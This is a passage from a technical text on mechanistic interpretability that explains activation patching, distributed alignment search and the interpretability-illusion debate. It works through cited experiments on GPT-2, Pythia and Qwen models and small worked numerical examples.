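The full patch is a route edit, but in this task it reaches almost everything a residual edit at the same token would, because the answer comes immediately after $D$ and only the output positions can read the $D$ token. The experiment therefore tests what later positions use from a state and doesn't compare a narrow edit with a broad one. For the same reason, the null results for $N$ and $B$ are strong evidence that nothing downstream uses the quotient stored there.

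The training data may have encouraged this outcome, because Darade and Thorat trained the models on all six orders of the three inputs. The $D$ token can depend on both $N$ and $B$ only when it comes last, which happens in two of the six orders. A model that relied on the $D$ token for the quotient would fail on the other four. Training on a single fixed order might produce a staged calculation instead.

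To find where the inputs come together, Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output positions. They masked each incoming attention connection over progressively more layers and kept the connections whose removal reduced accuracy. They then repeated the search from the positions where those connections began. The resulting circuit kept 20% of the candidate connections, counted layer by layer, and was still right 93.4% of the time. It carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output positions along mostly separate routes, and 17 of the 18 links between positions appeared in all three networks.

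The search shows that these connections are enough for most of the task, but others might be enough too. It also stops at the output positions, where the models combine the three inputs in a way that Darade and Thorat didn't trace, so the staged calculation could still take place there. The patches do rule out the possibility that the $D$ token performs this calculation and passes on the result.

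### Patching queries, keys and values separately

In the digit task, the keys and values changed together. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* patches queries, keys and values separately, on a task where each kind of information leads to a different answer. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is given a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and must name the letter in one of the shapes.

For example, the base image might show a star with A, a heart with B, a circle with C and a square with E, with a question about the star. The donor image might show a circle with W, a square with X, a star with Y and a heart with Z, with a question about the heart. The base run's answer after the edit shows what the patch moved.

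| Information from the donor | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | The letter in the base image's star |
| Request: find the heart | B | The letter in the base image's heart |
| Layout: the star is in panel 3 | C | The letter in the base image's panel 3 |
| Location: look in panel 4 | E | The letter in the base image's panel 4 |
| Answer | Z | The donor's letter |

With only two possible answers, several of these cases would look the same, but the five-way design can distinguish a head that passes on the question from one that passes on where to look.

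Heads in layers 15 to 21 compute the location at the word that names the shape. The researchers chose these heads using one set of image pairs, used a second set to decide how many heads to include, and measured the effects on 500 new pairs.

| Donor states used at the shape word | Heads | Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 8 | Request moves | 81.0% |
| Image keys | 8 | Layout moves | 83.1% |
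| Queries and image keys | 10 | Location moves | 95.0% |
| Image values | 16 | Answer unchanged | 95.4% |

The same patches on random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. So the queries supply the shape to look for, the keys supply each shape's position, and the match between them determines the location. Changing only one part produced a combination that neither prompt contained, such as the donor's question applied to the base image.

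The value patch leaves the answer unchanged because these heads copy the location of the panel they attend to, and panel 1 is in the same place in both images. The donor's values therefore contain the same location as the base run's. This null result comes from the choice of prompts, as with the identical keys at S1 in the IOI example, and doesn't show that the heads copy nothing.

A different group of 32 heads reads the image again at the colon just before the answer. Replacing the image values for these heads made the model give the donor's letter from the base run's panel (W in the example) in 93.7% of cases. This edit replaced values from the same image tokens as before, but for heads that read them at another position and mostly in later layers, where the letter matters.

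The query patch was less selective than the other two, moving the location instead of the request in 8.1% of cases. The eight heads are spread over several layers, and the earlier ones have begun to compute the location before the later ones run, so the later queries contain some information about it. When the researchers ranked heads by how much they moved the request minus how much they moved the location, they needed 128 heads, but these moved the request in 94.5% of cases and never moved the location. Editing only queries confined the change to one route, but that route could still carry more than one kind of information.

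### Replacing the whole state

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* also replaces the whole residual vector at one token and one layer. At the shape word, replacing it in the early layers moved the request, and replacing it at around layer 20 moved the location. This method moved the location in only 36.1% of cases, whereas patching the outputs of 16 selected heads at the same word moved it in 85.9%.

The broader edit had the smaller effect because it happened at a single layer. The 16 heads are in layers 15 to 21, and the heads that carry the location onward are mostly in layers 19 to 23. A replacement at layer 20 cannot affect heads that have already read the shape word. Some of the 16 heads run after the replacement, and they still compare the request with the base image. Patching the outputs of the 16 heads changed each head's contribution in its own layer.

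The same edit at the colon moved different information depending on the layer. Up to layer 20 it had almost no effect. Between layers 23 and 29 it moved the location in up to 78.6% of cases, and from layer 30 it copied the donor's letter in at least 95%. The bracket models show a similar change. When Sharma and colleagues restored the correct state at the closing bracket before the layer 1 attention, the model didn't recover at all, because the opener's type hadn't reached that position yet. Restoring it after the attention brought complete recovery, which was guaranteed because no later layer brings in information from other positions.

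Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied tasks in which a model answers a request about a context, such as a question about a story. They took the whole residual vector at the last token of a donor prompt and put it into a base prompt with a different story and question. At the right layer, this edit could make the model answer the donor question using the base story. For example, if the donor question was about the main character's name and the base question was about the city, the edited model named the main character of the base story.

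In Pythia-2.8b, replacing the vector around layer 16 with one from a donor prompt made the model answer the donor prompt's question using the original prompt's story, as reliably as it normally answers questions. Replacing the vector before layer 13 had no effect, and replacing it after layer 27 made the model give the donor prompt's answer. Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on tasks including translation, factual recall and code. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the recombined answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. The edit also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other.

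The edit replaces every direction of the stream, but only at one position. In the middle layers, the vector at the last token seems to represent the request, while the earlier tokens still hold the details of the story. Later layers then use the request to retrieve the answer. So choosing the position and layer of an edit can separate these two kinds of information, even when the edit doesn't separate directions or readers.

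Editing only the attention patterns worked less well than editing the residual stream. Variengien and Winsor built reference prompts that combined each base story with the donor's question, and recorded where every head attended in the story. They then imposed these attention patterns on the base run, without changing the request in the residual stream. The correct recombined answer had a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 after the residual edit.

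The late MLPs account for much of the difference. They contributed about as much to the answer after the residual edit as in the reference prompts, but 26% less after the attention edit. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the MLPs could still read the original request, detected that the retrieved word conflicted with it, and suppressed that word. They didn't test this explanation, but it matches a drawback of route edits, which can leave the stream inconsistent with what the head has copied.

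The relevant figure for the claim that the vector at the last token represents the request is 0.69. Not all of it can be attributed to the QK route, because late MLPs also read the vector. The 0.14 includes the MLPs' response to a conflict that the edit created, so it doesn't cleanly measure the QK route either.

The clean result also doesn't identify a circuit. When Variengien and Winsor looked for the components that wrote the answer in Pythia-2.8b, on average only 18% of the most important ones were the same from one prompt to another. Some heads copied the city's name only if it was a particular city, such as Valencia. The state at the last token had a consistent role across prompts even though the components that responded to it varied.

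This consistency makes the edit useful even without a circuit. Variengien and Winsor added distracting text to stories to make the models name the wrong city, and Pythia-12b answered only 15.5% of the questions correctly. Replacing its state at the last token with one from a single trusted prompt raised its accuracy to 97.5%, but they tested only one kind of question and a few distractors.

The main exception was a simple pattern-completion task in large models, where replacing the state at the last token didn't reliably recombine the request and the context. The request in this task is a short sequence that appeared earlier, and the model has to produce the token that followed it. Variengien and Winsor suspect that large models process the request and retrieve the answer in overlapping layers because both steps are easy. If so, there would be no layer at which the request is complete but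 retrieval hasn't begun.

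## When an edit produces an effect the model does not normally produce

Most of the directions edited so far came from a head's weights or a probe, and the researcher then checked whether editing them changed the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead searches for directions that, when edited, change the output as the researcher predicted. This makes it good at finding effective edits, but an edit can also work by activating a path through the network that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

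### How DAS trains a subspace

Suppose a researcher believes that one state at END encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. The base prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The donor prompt swaps the first two names, so its state should steer later heads away from the first name. The first name in the base prompt is Mary, so a patch that transfers only this information should make the model answer "John".

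DAS starts with a random subspace, patches it from the donor run into the base run, and measures how far the model is from the predicted answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the subspace and leaves the model's weights alone. The usual objective is the cross-entropy

$$L(P) = -\log p\big(y \mid x,\; h + PP^{\top}\Delta\big)$$

where $x$ is the base prompt, $y$ the predicted answer, $\Delta$ the donor state minus the base state, and the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. After training, the researcher applies the patch to new prompts and often reports the interchange accuracy, the share of prompts on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. The objective depends only on the output, so it rewards a subspace equally whichever path the effect takes.

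### A path that opens only under the edit

Makelov and colleagues showed how to build a misleading direction from two perpendicular directions of length 1, $a$ and $b$. They call $a$ causally disconnected because the state varies along it from prompt to prompt but no later component reads it. They call $b$ dormant because later components read it but the state has the same value along it on every normal prompt. Patching either one alone therefore has no effect.

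Their sum behaves differently. Patching along $v = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ adds

$$(v \cdot \Delta)\,v = \tfrac{1}{2}(a \cdot \Delta)(a + b)$$

because $b \cdot \Delta = 0$. A reader with matrix $W$ maps $a$ to zero and receives $\tfrac{1}{2}(a\cdot\Delta)\,Wb$. The patch measures a difference along the unread direction and writes half of it along the dormant one. With unequal weights $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, the factor of one half becomes $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A method that searches for the largest effect will therefore tend to mix the two equally.

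A network with three hidden neurons illustrates the effect. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs the third neuron plus twice the second, so it copies its input. The base input is 1 and the donor input is 5.

| Patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
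| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Neuron 3 normally carries the input to the output. The diagonal direction doesn't involve neuron 3, yet patching that direction also gives the donor's output. The two runs differ by 4 on neuron 1, so the patch moves neuron 2 from 0 to 2, and its output weight of 2 turns this into a change of 4 in the output. A researcher who saw only the outputs could conclude that the first two neurons encode the input.

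### The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in the IOI circuit, at the layer 8 MLP. This MLP comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it, so there was little reason to expect the name-order signal to matter there. Its output matrix maps the activations of 3,072 neurons to the 768 entries of the stream, so the matrix's kernel has at least 2,304 dimensions. The activations can therefore vary with name order in many ways that never reach the stream.

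They trained one direction in these neurons at END and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, and tested both on sentence templates, names, objects and places that weren't in the training prompts. A positive percentage in the table means the patch moved the logit difference towards the wrong name, as intended.

| Patch at END | Reduction in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
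| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part in the kernel | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction of the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but patching all its neurons slightly strengthened it. The kernel part of the trained direction has length 0.65 and the readable part 0.75, close to the equal mixture the construction predicts. The kernel part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the readable part. After the patch, the MLP wrote a strong name-order signal along the direction that steers the name movers, where it normally writes a weak one.

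The direction might still reflect something the MLP had learned. To test this, Makelov and colleagues generated an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the usual size, and trained a direction in its neurons. They patched along this direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had. The effect therefore doesn't require anything the MLP learned, only its position between components that exchange the signal through the stream.

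This makes similar directions likely in many other MLPs. If two components communicate along a direction of the stream, every MLP between them receives that signal, and its neuron activations will usually vary with it, even within the kernel. The output matrix can also write along almost any direction of the stream, including the one that matters. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL when they trained MLP directions to change the city the model output for a landmark. The patches often worked, but patching only the readable part, or the whole MLP, had little effect. They also showed that such patches correspond closely to a kind of weight edit used to change stored facts, so an edit of that kind can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact.

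### Checking a direction against what later heads read

By contrast, the direction trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues patched only the part that the name movers' queries read. That part has 91% of the direction's length.

The trained direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of the name movers' attention scores, where random directions would have about 0.03, so the name movers can read the trained direction. The S-inhibition heads write along it, as expected, and the states of normal prompts differ clearly along it according to name order. The illusory MLP direction did not have all three properties.

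Patching the residual stream instead of an MLP also helps. At the END position, the stream after layer 8 already contains every earlier component's contribution, so none can bypass a patch there. An MLP patch leaves the signal in the stream unchanged and adds a competing one. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend training directions in the residual stream.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

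Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions are common but object to calling them illusions. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, also co-authored the conference version of the paper they are answering.

Their main argument concerns the test for an illusion, which removes a direction's kernel part and checks whether the effect survives. The directions along which a network's state varies across inputs need not be perpendicular to the kernel of the next matrix. In the three-neuron network, normal states vary along $(1, 0, 1)$, which has a large component that does not affect the output. A direction that matches the model's representation may therefore also have a large kernel part, and so may a single neuron in ordinary activation patching.

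Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with neuron 3, which carries the signal in the three-neuron network. The readable part of its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching the neuron changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching with this shorter vector changes it only to 1.8, so the test makes a faithful neuron look illusory.

The result depends on the first step of a standard subspace patch, which rescales a direction to length 1. Applying the same arithmetic to both directions shows that rescaling closes the gap completely here, although Wu and colleagues expect it to widen the gap.

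| Direction | Full patch | Readable part, original length | Readable part, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the test rates the faithful neuron as more illusory than the diagonal direction, and with rescaling it rates neither as illusory. This network has one output, so its output weights read only one direction, and the readable part of any other direction lies along it. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the faithful direction here. The failure is less serious for the MLP in GPT-2, because its output matrix reads 768 dimensions and the whole-MLP patch and the random weights provide separate evidence.

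They also question whether patching the MLP direction worked at all. The patched model gave the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, although GPT-2 small normally solves the task on 91.6%. They had seen interchange accuracies of around 85% in their own work on a larger model, so they read 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that four heads write the position signal and three heads are its main readers. One component that removes half of the logit difference can therefore matter without changing the top answer by itself. The low accuracy rules out the claim that the MLP direction controls the answer, but it doesn't explain why editing a component that contributes almost nothing as a whole produces nearly half the required effect.

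Researchers still disagree about how to describe a path that only an edit activates. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about latent causal structure. The computation $x - x + x$, for example, copies its input, and one can identify either positive term as the copy. Makelov and colleagues concede that their own example, a three-neuron network, also has no uniquely correct description, because in rotated coordinates the diagonal direction carries the signal and another direction becomes dormant. They also accept that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one.

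They think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and they argue that heads and MLPs are natural boundaries because the two do different kinds of work. No experiment settles which unit of explanation is right, but the −8% and the random-weight result are strong evidence against the narrower claim that the model normally passes name order through the layer 8 MLP.

### Why part of a state can have more effect than the whole

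Tanyel and Ayvaz treated the question of cancellation as one of size. Their reference for any trained patch is what they call whole-state patching, which replaces the entire state at the same site. It requires no training and transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that site.

Let $z$ be the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the base answer, and let $g$ be the gradient of $z$ with respect to the state, taken midway between the base and donor states. To first order, adding a vector to the state changes $z$ by that vector's dot product with $g$. A patch along a direction $d$ of length 1 adds $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

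$$e(d) = (g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$. Their effects add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{D} (g \cdot d_k)(d_k \cdot \Delta) = g \cdot \Delta$$

which is the first-order effect of whole-state patching. This is why one part can exceed the whole, and it does so exactly when the effects of the other parts sum to a negative number. Averaging over pairs of prompts doesn't change the argument.

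The three-neuron network is linear, so the effects of the separate patches add exactly. Patching the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by +4, patching $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by −4, and patching neuron 3 changes it by +4. The total is +4, the same as patching the whole state. The first two effects cancel when the whole state is patched, so they become visible only when a patch changes one of those directions without the other.

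The largest effect of any single direction on one pair is

$$e_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g\cdot\Delta + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)$$

and the best direction lies midway between $g$ and $\Delta$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of the whole state. In the three-neuron network the angle is about 72 degrees, so the best direction changes the output by 8.3 and makes it 9.3, far beyond the donor's 5. At 90 degrees whole-state patching has no effect, but the best direction still has one. This is the disconnected-plus-dormant mixture again, with $\Delta$ as the unread variation and $g$ as the direction that the input leaves unchanged.

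A larger effect than that of the whole state is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates the information more cleanly. Comparing the two effects also doesn't detect every illusion, since the diagonal direction and the whole state have the same effect in the three-neuron network. A larger effect doesn't completely discredit a direction either. The residual direction that passed the name mover checks had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The excess goes beyond what the state normally contributes, but the other evidence for the direction remains valid.

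### What the training objective contributes

The network determines how large an effect a single direction can have, and the objective determines how close training comes to that limit. Cross-entropy keeps falling until the predicted answer has a probability of 1, so it usually rewards a patch for moving the output further than the donor prompt itself would. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error that aims at a target:

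$$L(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(e_i(d) - T_i\big)^2$$

The total effect for pair $i$, $T_i$, is the change in $z$ when the donor prompt replaces the whole base prompt. Overshooting $T_i$ is penalized as much as falling short of it.

The first comparison of the objectives was at the final state of the last token, where whole-state patching has exactly the effect $T$ because nothing else feeds into the logits. Training with both objectives started from the same random directions, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The effect of cross-entropy DAS exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$. With squared error, the effect differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0%. Only the objective differed, so it accounts for most of the excess.

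The geometry allows such effects to be large. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the change in state and the direction that the logits depend on was 79.7 degrees, which allows an effect up to about 3.3 times that of the whole state. The limit is lower on some tasks. In IOI with twenty names, no single direction at the final state exceeded $T$ in any model, but DAS did so in every model when it trained 16 or more dimensions.

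A second difference between the prompts might have produced the excess by weakening the whole-state effect. Some of the grammar tasks, for instance, changed the subject from "senators" to "minister", which is a different noun as well as a different number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differed only in number, and cross-entropy DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations.

Inside the network, a single site usually contributes only part of $T$, so the choice of target matters more. In six models with up to a billion parameters, cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position. A squared-error loss with $T$ as its target, which trains one site to produce the effect of the whole prompt, also overshot, by a median of 0.09 times $T$, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy. When the target was the site's own whole-state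 effect, the same loss produced a result close to that effect.

Published rankings based on raw effect partly reward methods for optimizing for large effects. CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating linguistic information, scores a method by how far its patches move the output. DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. But when the benchmark subtracted each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS outscored whole-state patching only in the two smallest of nine models.

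### Residual edits that act through later attention

At 4,300 of the sites inside the network, cross-entropy DAS changed the output although the reference, whole-state patching, showed no significant positive effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the reference again at each site by patching the site together with one other region of the same layer and measuring how much the site added to the effect. The DAS effects at these sites were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$, but one in ten was above 0.43.

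Most of this effect passes through later attention. Freezing the later attention weights at their base-run values removed 75% of the DAS effect at the 4,300 sites. Across all 18,221 sites, freezing removed 58% of the extra effect DAS had over whole-state patching, but it reduced the effect of whole-state patches only slightly. A trained edit to the residual stream can therefore depend heavily on later QK routes, even on tasks where copying the full state barely uses them.

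A film review example shows how much this varies between sites. Given "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", Qwen2.5-0.5B predicts "great". The donor review is negative. The test pairs also include negative reviews with positive donors. The table gives average effects as multiples of $T$. One row uses a different template, about a doctor.

| Site | Whole state | DAS | DAS, later attention frozen |
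|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 (doctor) | About 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Freezing attention removes nearly all the excess at "cherished". In one training run, the patch increased a later head's attention from the last token to this word when the donor review was negative. When the donor review was positive, patching the same direction reduced that attention and moved the answer by only 0.03 times $T$. A direction that simply encoded sentiment should move the answer with either donor, so this one seems to work largely by controlling whether the last token attends to the edited word.

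The explanation again involves the angle between two vectors. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of a later head's attention score with respect to the state at the edited position. Whole-state patching changes the score by $g_s\cdot\Delta$, and a patch along $d$ changes it by

$$(g_s \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If $g_s$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, the whole-state patch leaves the score unchanged, but patching only along the direction midway between them raises it by half the product of their lengths. If that product is 10, the score rises by 5, which is enough to raise an attention weight from 0.02 to 0.75. The head then copies far more from a position that normally contributes little.

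This account is exact only for small changes and for heads in the next layer. At "cherished", no head in the next layer raised its attention by more than 0.02, so the edit changed attention only after further processing. Freezing all later heads at once doesn't identify which ones are responsible, although freezing them only at the last token removed 43% of the overall excess.

An effect can depend on attention and still be natural. The name-order signal in IOI normally works by redirecting the name movers, so freezing attention should remove much of its normal effect too. Freezing attention identifies the route an effect takes, while whole-state patching shows whether the site produces a comparable effect when it receives the model's own state intact. At "very" in the doctor template, most of the DAS effect remained with attention frozen, but patching the whole state had almost no effect.

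### States outside the model's usual range

In the three-neuron network, the illusory patch produced the hidden state $(3, 2, 1)$. No input can produce this state, because on every input the second neuron is 0 and the other two are equal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching commonly produces such states. For example, if the normal states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, copying the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. Patching single coordinates between enough pairs of normal states will eventually produce a state outside the normal region, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

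Grant and colleagues found the same in practice for three methods: shifting a state along the average difference between two groups, replacing it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. The edited states differed more from normal states than two sets of normal states differed from each other. They don't take this as evidence that the methods' conclusions are wrong. Whether the difference matters depends on which parts of the model read it and on what the researcher claims.

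A departure $\delta$ is harmless to a computation $f$ on a set of states $X$ if

$$f(h + \delta) = f(h) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } X$$

This covers changes in the kernel of the next matrix and changes that a nonlinear computation ignores. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a value, moving it from 1 to 3 makes no difference. But if $f$ stands for all the remaining layers together, a change that leaves their final output intact can still alter a layer in between. The edit would then undermine a claim about that layer, even though it would not affect a claim about the output.

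Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes dormant changes in behaviour. A hidden pathway can produce exactly the output the researcher predicted and so appear to confirm the wrong mechanism. A dormant change has no visible effect on the experiment's prompts but could appear in another context.

The state $(3, 2, 1)$ departs from normal states in two ways, one harmless and one harmful. Nothing reads neuron 1, so its change from 1 to 3 doesn't matter, and a change to 100 wouldn't either. The smaller change in neuron 2 produces the entire effect. Distance from normal states is therefore a poor measure of harm unless it accounts for which directions later components read. The size of the edit isn't much help either, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the donor and base states.

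As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS training that keeps edited states closer to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the term reduced the departure from normal states without making the patches less accurate. A version that applies only to the directions under study improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs in small synthetic tasks. They present the method as an initial step, and it reduces harmless departures as well as harmful ones.

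Whole-state patching avoids unnatural states at the edited position because the donor run produced the state there. That state can still combine unnaturally with the base run's states at other positions. In Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the full states at the adjective and the verb of a film review, in each of two neighbouring layers. The answer moved 20% and 22% further than when they replaced the entire prompt.

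## Measuring damage and compensation in later layers

Freezing the later attention weights removed most of the effect of some trained directions, which showed that the effect passed through attention. Comparing results with and without freezing can also locate the readers of any other edit. This depends on separating an edit's direct effect from the effect it has by changing how later components behave.

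### Total, direct and indirect effects

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, explain the distinction with a diagram of three nodes. A component A affects the output $z$ directly. It also affects a later component C, which affects $z$ in turn. Suppose an edit changes A from $a$ to $a'$, and let $c(a)$ be the value that C computes when A has the value $a$. Then

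$$\text{total} = z\big(a', c(a')\big) - z\big(a, c(a)\big)$$

$$\text{direct} = z\big(a', c(a)\big) - z\big(a, c(a)\big)$$

$$\text{indirect} = z\big(a, c(a')\big) - z\big(a, c(a)\big)$$

The total effect of editing A is measured with C free to respond to the edit, and the direct effect with C held at its base value. The indirect effect is measured with A unedited and C set to the value it would have had after the edit.

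In this example, ablating A changes its value from 4 to 0, and C rises from 1 to 3 in response. The table compares a network that outputs A + C with one that outputs the same sum capped at 5.

| Run | A | C | Output, sum | Output, sum capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A ablated, C recomputed | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A ablated, C frozen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A unedited, C as after the ablation | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

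In both networks the ablation lowers the output by 2 with C recomputed and by 4 with C frozen, so C's response compensates for 2. In the first network the indirect effect is also +2, and adding it to the direct effect of −4 gives the total effect of −2. In the second network the indirect effect is 0, because the output is already at its limit while A is active, so the direct and indirect effects add up to −4 instead of −2. Lieberum and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this holds only when the two changes don't interact.

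Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives an exact expression for the missing part when a researcher edits two layers. Let $z(s,t)$ be the output with the first edit at strength $s$ and the second at strength $t$, where 0 means no edit and 1 the full edit. In a smooth network,

$$z(1,1) - z(1,0) - z(0,1) + z(0,0) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt$$

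The left side is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. For the ablation of A and the response of C, it equals $3 - 1 - 7 + 5 = 0$ in the first network and $3 - 1 - 5 + 5 = 2$ in the second. The derivation doesn't guarantee that this term is small. Khemais found a measurable interaction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three of five versions of the IOI task.

Direct and total effects also differ in large models. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They calculated each component's direct effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding, with the final normalisation scale fixed. They measured its total effect by patching in its output from a question with a different correct letter.

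Among the 45 components with the largest direct effects, the total effect followed the direct effect only loosely. The top two had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later layers weaken logits that are too strong, though Lieberum and colleagues didn't test this. Head 24.18 had an unusually large total effect, mostly because it supplies information to the queries of later heads that copy the answer letter. Some of the gap between the two effects may come from differences in how they were measured, since one method mixes states from two prompts and the other fixes the scale.

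### Comparing frozen and recomputed runs

To find out whether particular later components contributed to an edit's effect, a researcher needs three runs:

1. Run the base prompt and store the outputs of the later components.
2. Run it again with the edit, and recompute everything after the edit.
3. Repeat the edited run, but overwrite the outputs of the chosen components with their stored values.

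The difference in output between the second and third runs is the effect of the chosen components' response to the edit. Freezing a head's whole output blocks both its QK and OV routes. If only its attention weights are frozen, the QK route is blocked but the head can still copy changed content through the OV route. Path patching extends this by freezing all heads except the ones under study.

Because effects interact, the result for one component can depend on what else the researcher freezes. Suppose an ablation would lower the output by 2, but either of two later heads can make up the whole loss if the other doesn't. Freezing either head alone doesn't change the output, because the other compensates, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Freezing both lets the output fall by 2. The researcher can also start with every later component frozen and release one at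 a time, and here releasing either head restores the full 2.

### Removing a position code from GPT-2 small

An experiment on GPT-2 small shows how researchers look for the readers of a subspace. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*) found that five early heads write each token's position into the stream again, after the embedding has already encoded it. These are heads 1.2, 1.3, 1.8 and 1.10 in layer 1 and head 2.7 in layer 2. The new code lies mostly in different directions from the embedding's. Ten dimensions hold 99.8% of the variance of the embedding's position code, but they hold only 0.2% to 18.8% of the variance of the heads' positional signals.

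Adler and colleagues found a 20-dimensional subspace that captures 88% of the variance in the five heads' combined output. They removed it from the heads' outputs as the model processed web text, and left the embedding's own position code in the stream.

| What the edit removed | Rise in next-token loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The position subspace, from the heads that write it | 0.0117 |
| The same subspace, from layer 1 heads that don't write it | 0.0003 |
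| A random 20-dimensional subspace | 0.0011 |

The model therefore uses the second code even though the first is still available. Adler and colleagues emphasise that the first figure is 38 times the second, but that comparison is a weak test because heads that don't write the code have little of it to remove. The first figure is about 11 times the third, but the random subspace isn't matched for the amount removed either. Twenty random directions out of 768 contain about 2.6% of a vector's squared length on average, while position accounts for most of the variation in what these five heads write. Part of the difference in loss could therefore come from how much each edit removed.

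To find the readers, Adler and colleagues measured how much each later head's attention pattern changed under the ablation. The changes were largest in layer 2 and shrank in deeper layers. This method detects heads whose QK route responds, but a value map or an MLP could read the position code without any change in attention. The method also detects indirect effects, since a head in layer 5 might attend differently because a layer 2 head wrote something different. Even a layer 2 head may be responding to a change in the layer 1 MLP's output.

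To test whether one head reads the code directly, a researcher could recompute that head's queries and keys from the edited stream with everything in between frozen. A change in its attention still wouldn't establish that the head contributed to the loss. To test that, the researcher could repeat the ablation with the layer 2 attention patterns frozen and measure how much of the 0.0117 remained.

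The average loss also hides differences between tokens. The ablation raised the loss by 0.028 for tokens inside numbers and by 0.016 for tokens that begin a word. The loss rose by only 0.002 for punctuation and fell by 0.006 for tokens that continue a word.

### Self-repair

A small change in output may also mean that later components compensated for the damage. Wang and colleagues found this in the IOI circuit when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then identified eight backup heads that had taken over. Four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the other four had attended to the subject at least as much as to the indirect object.

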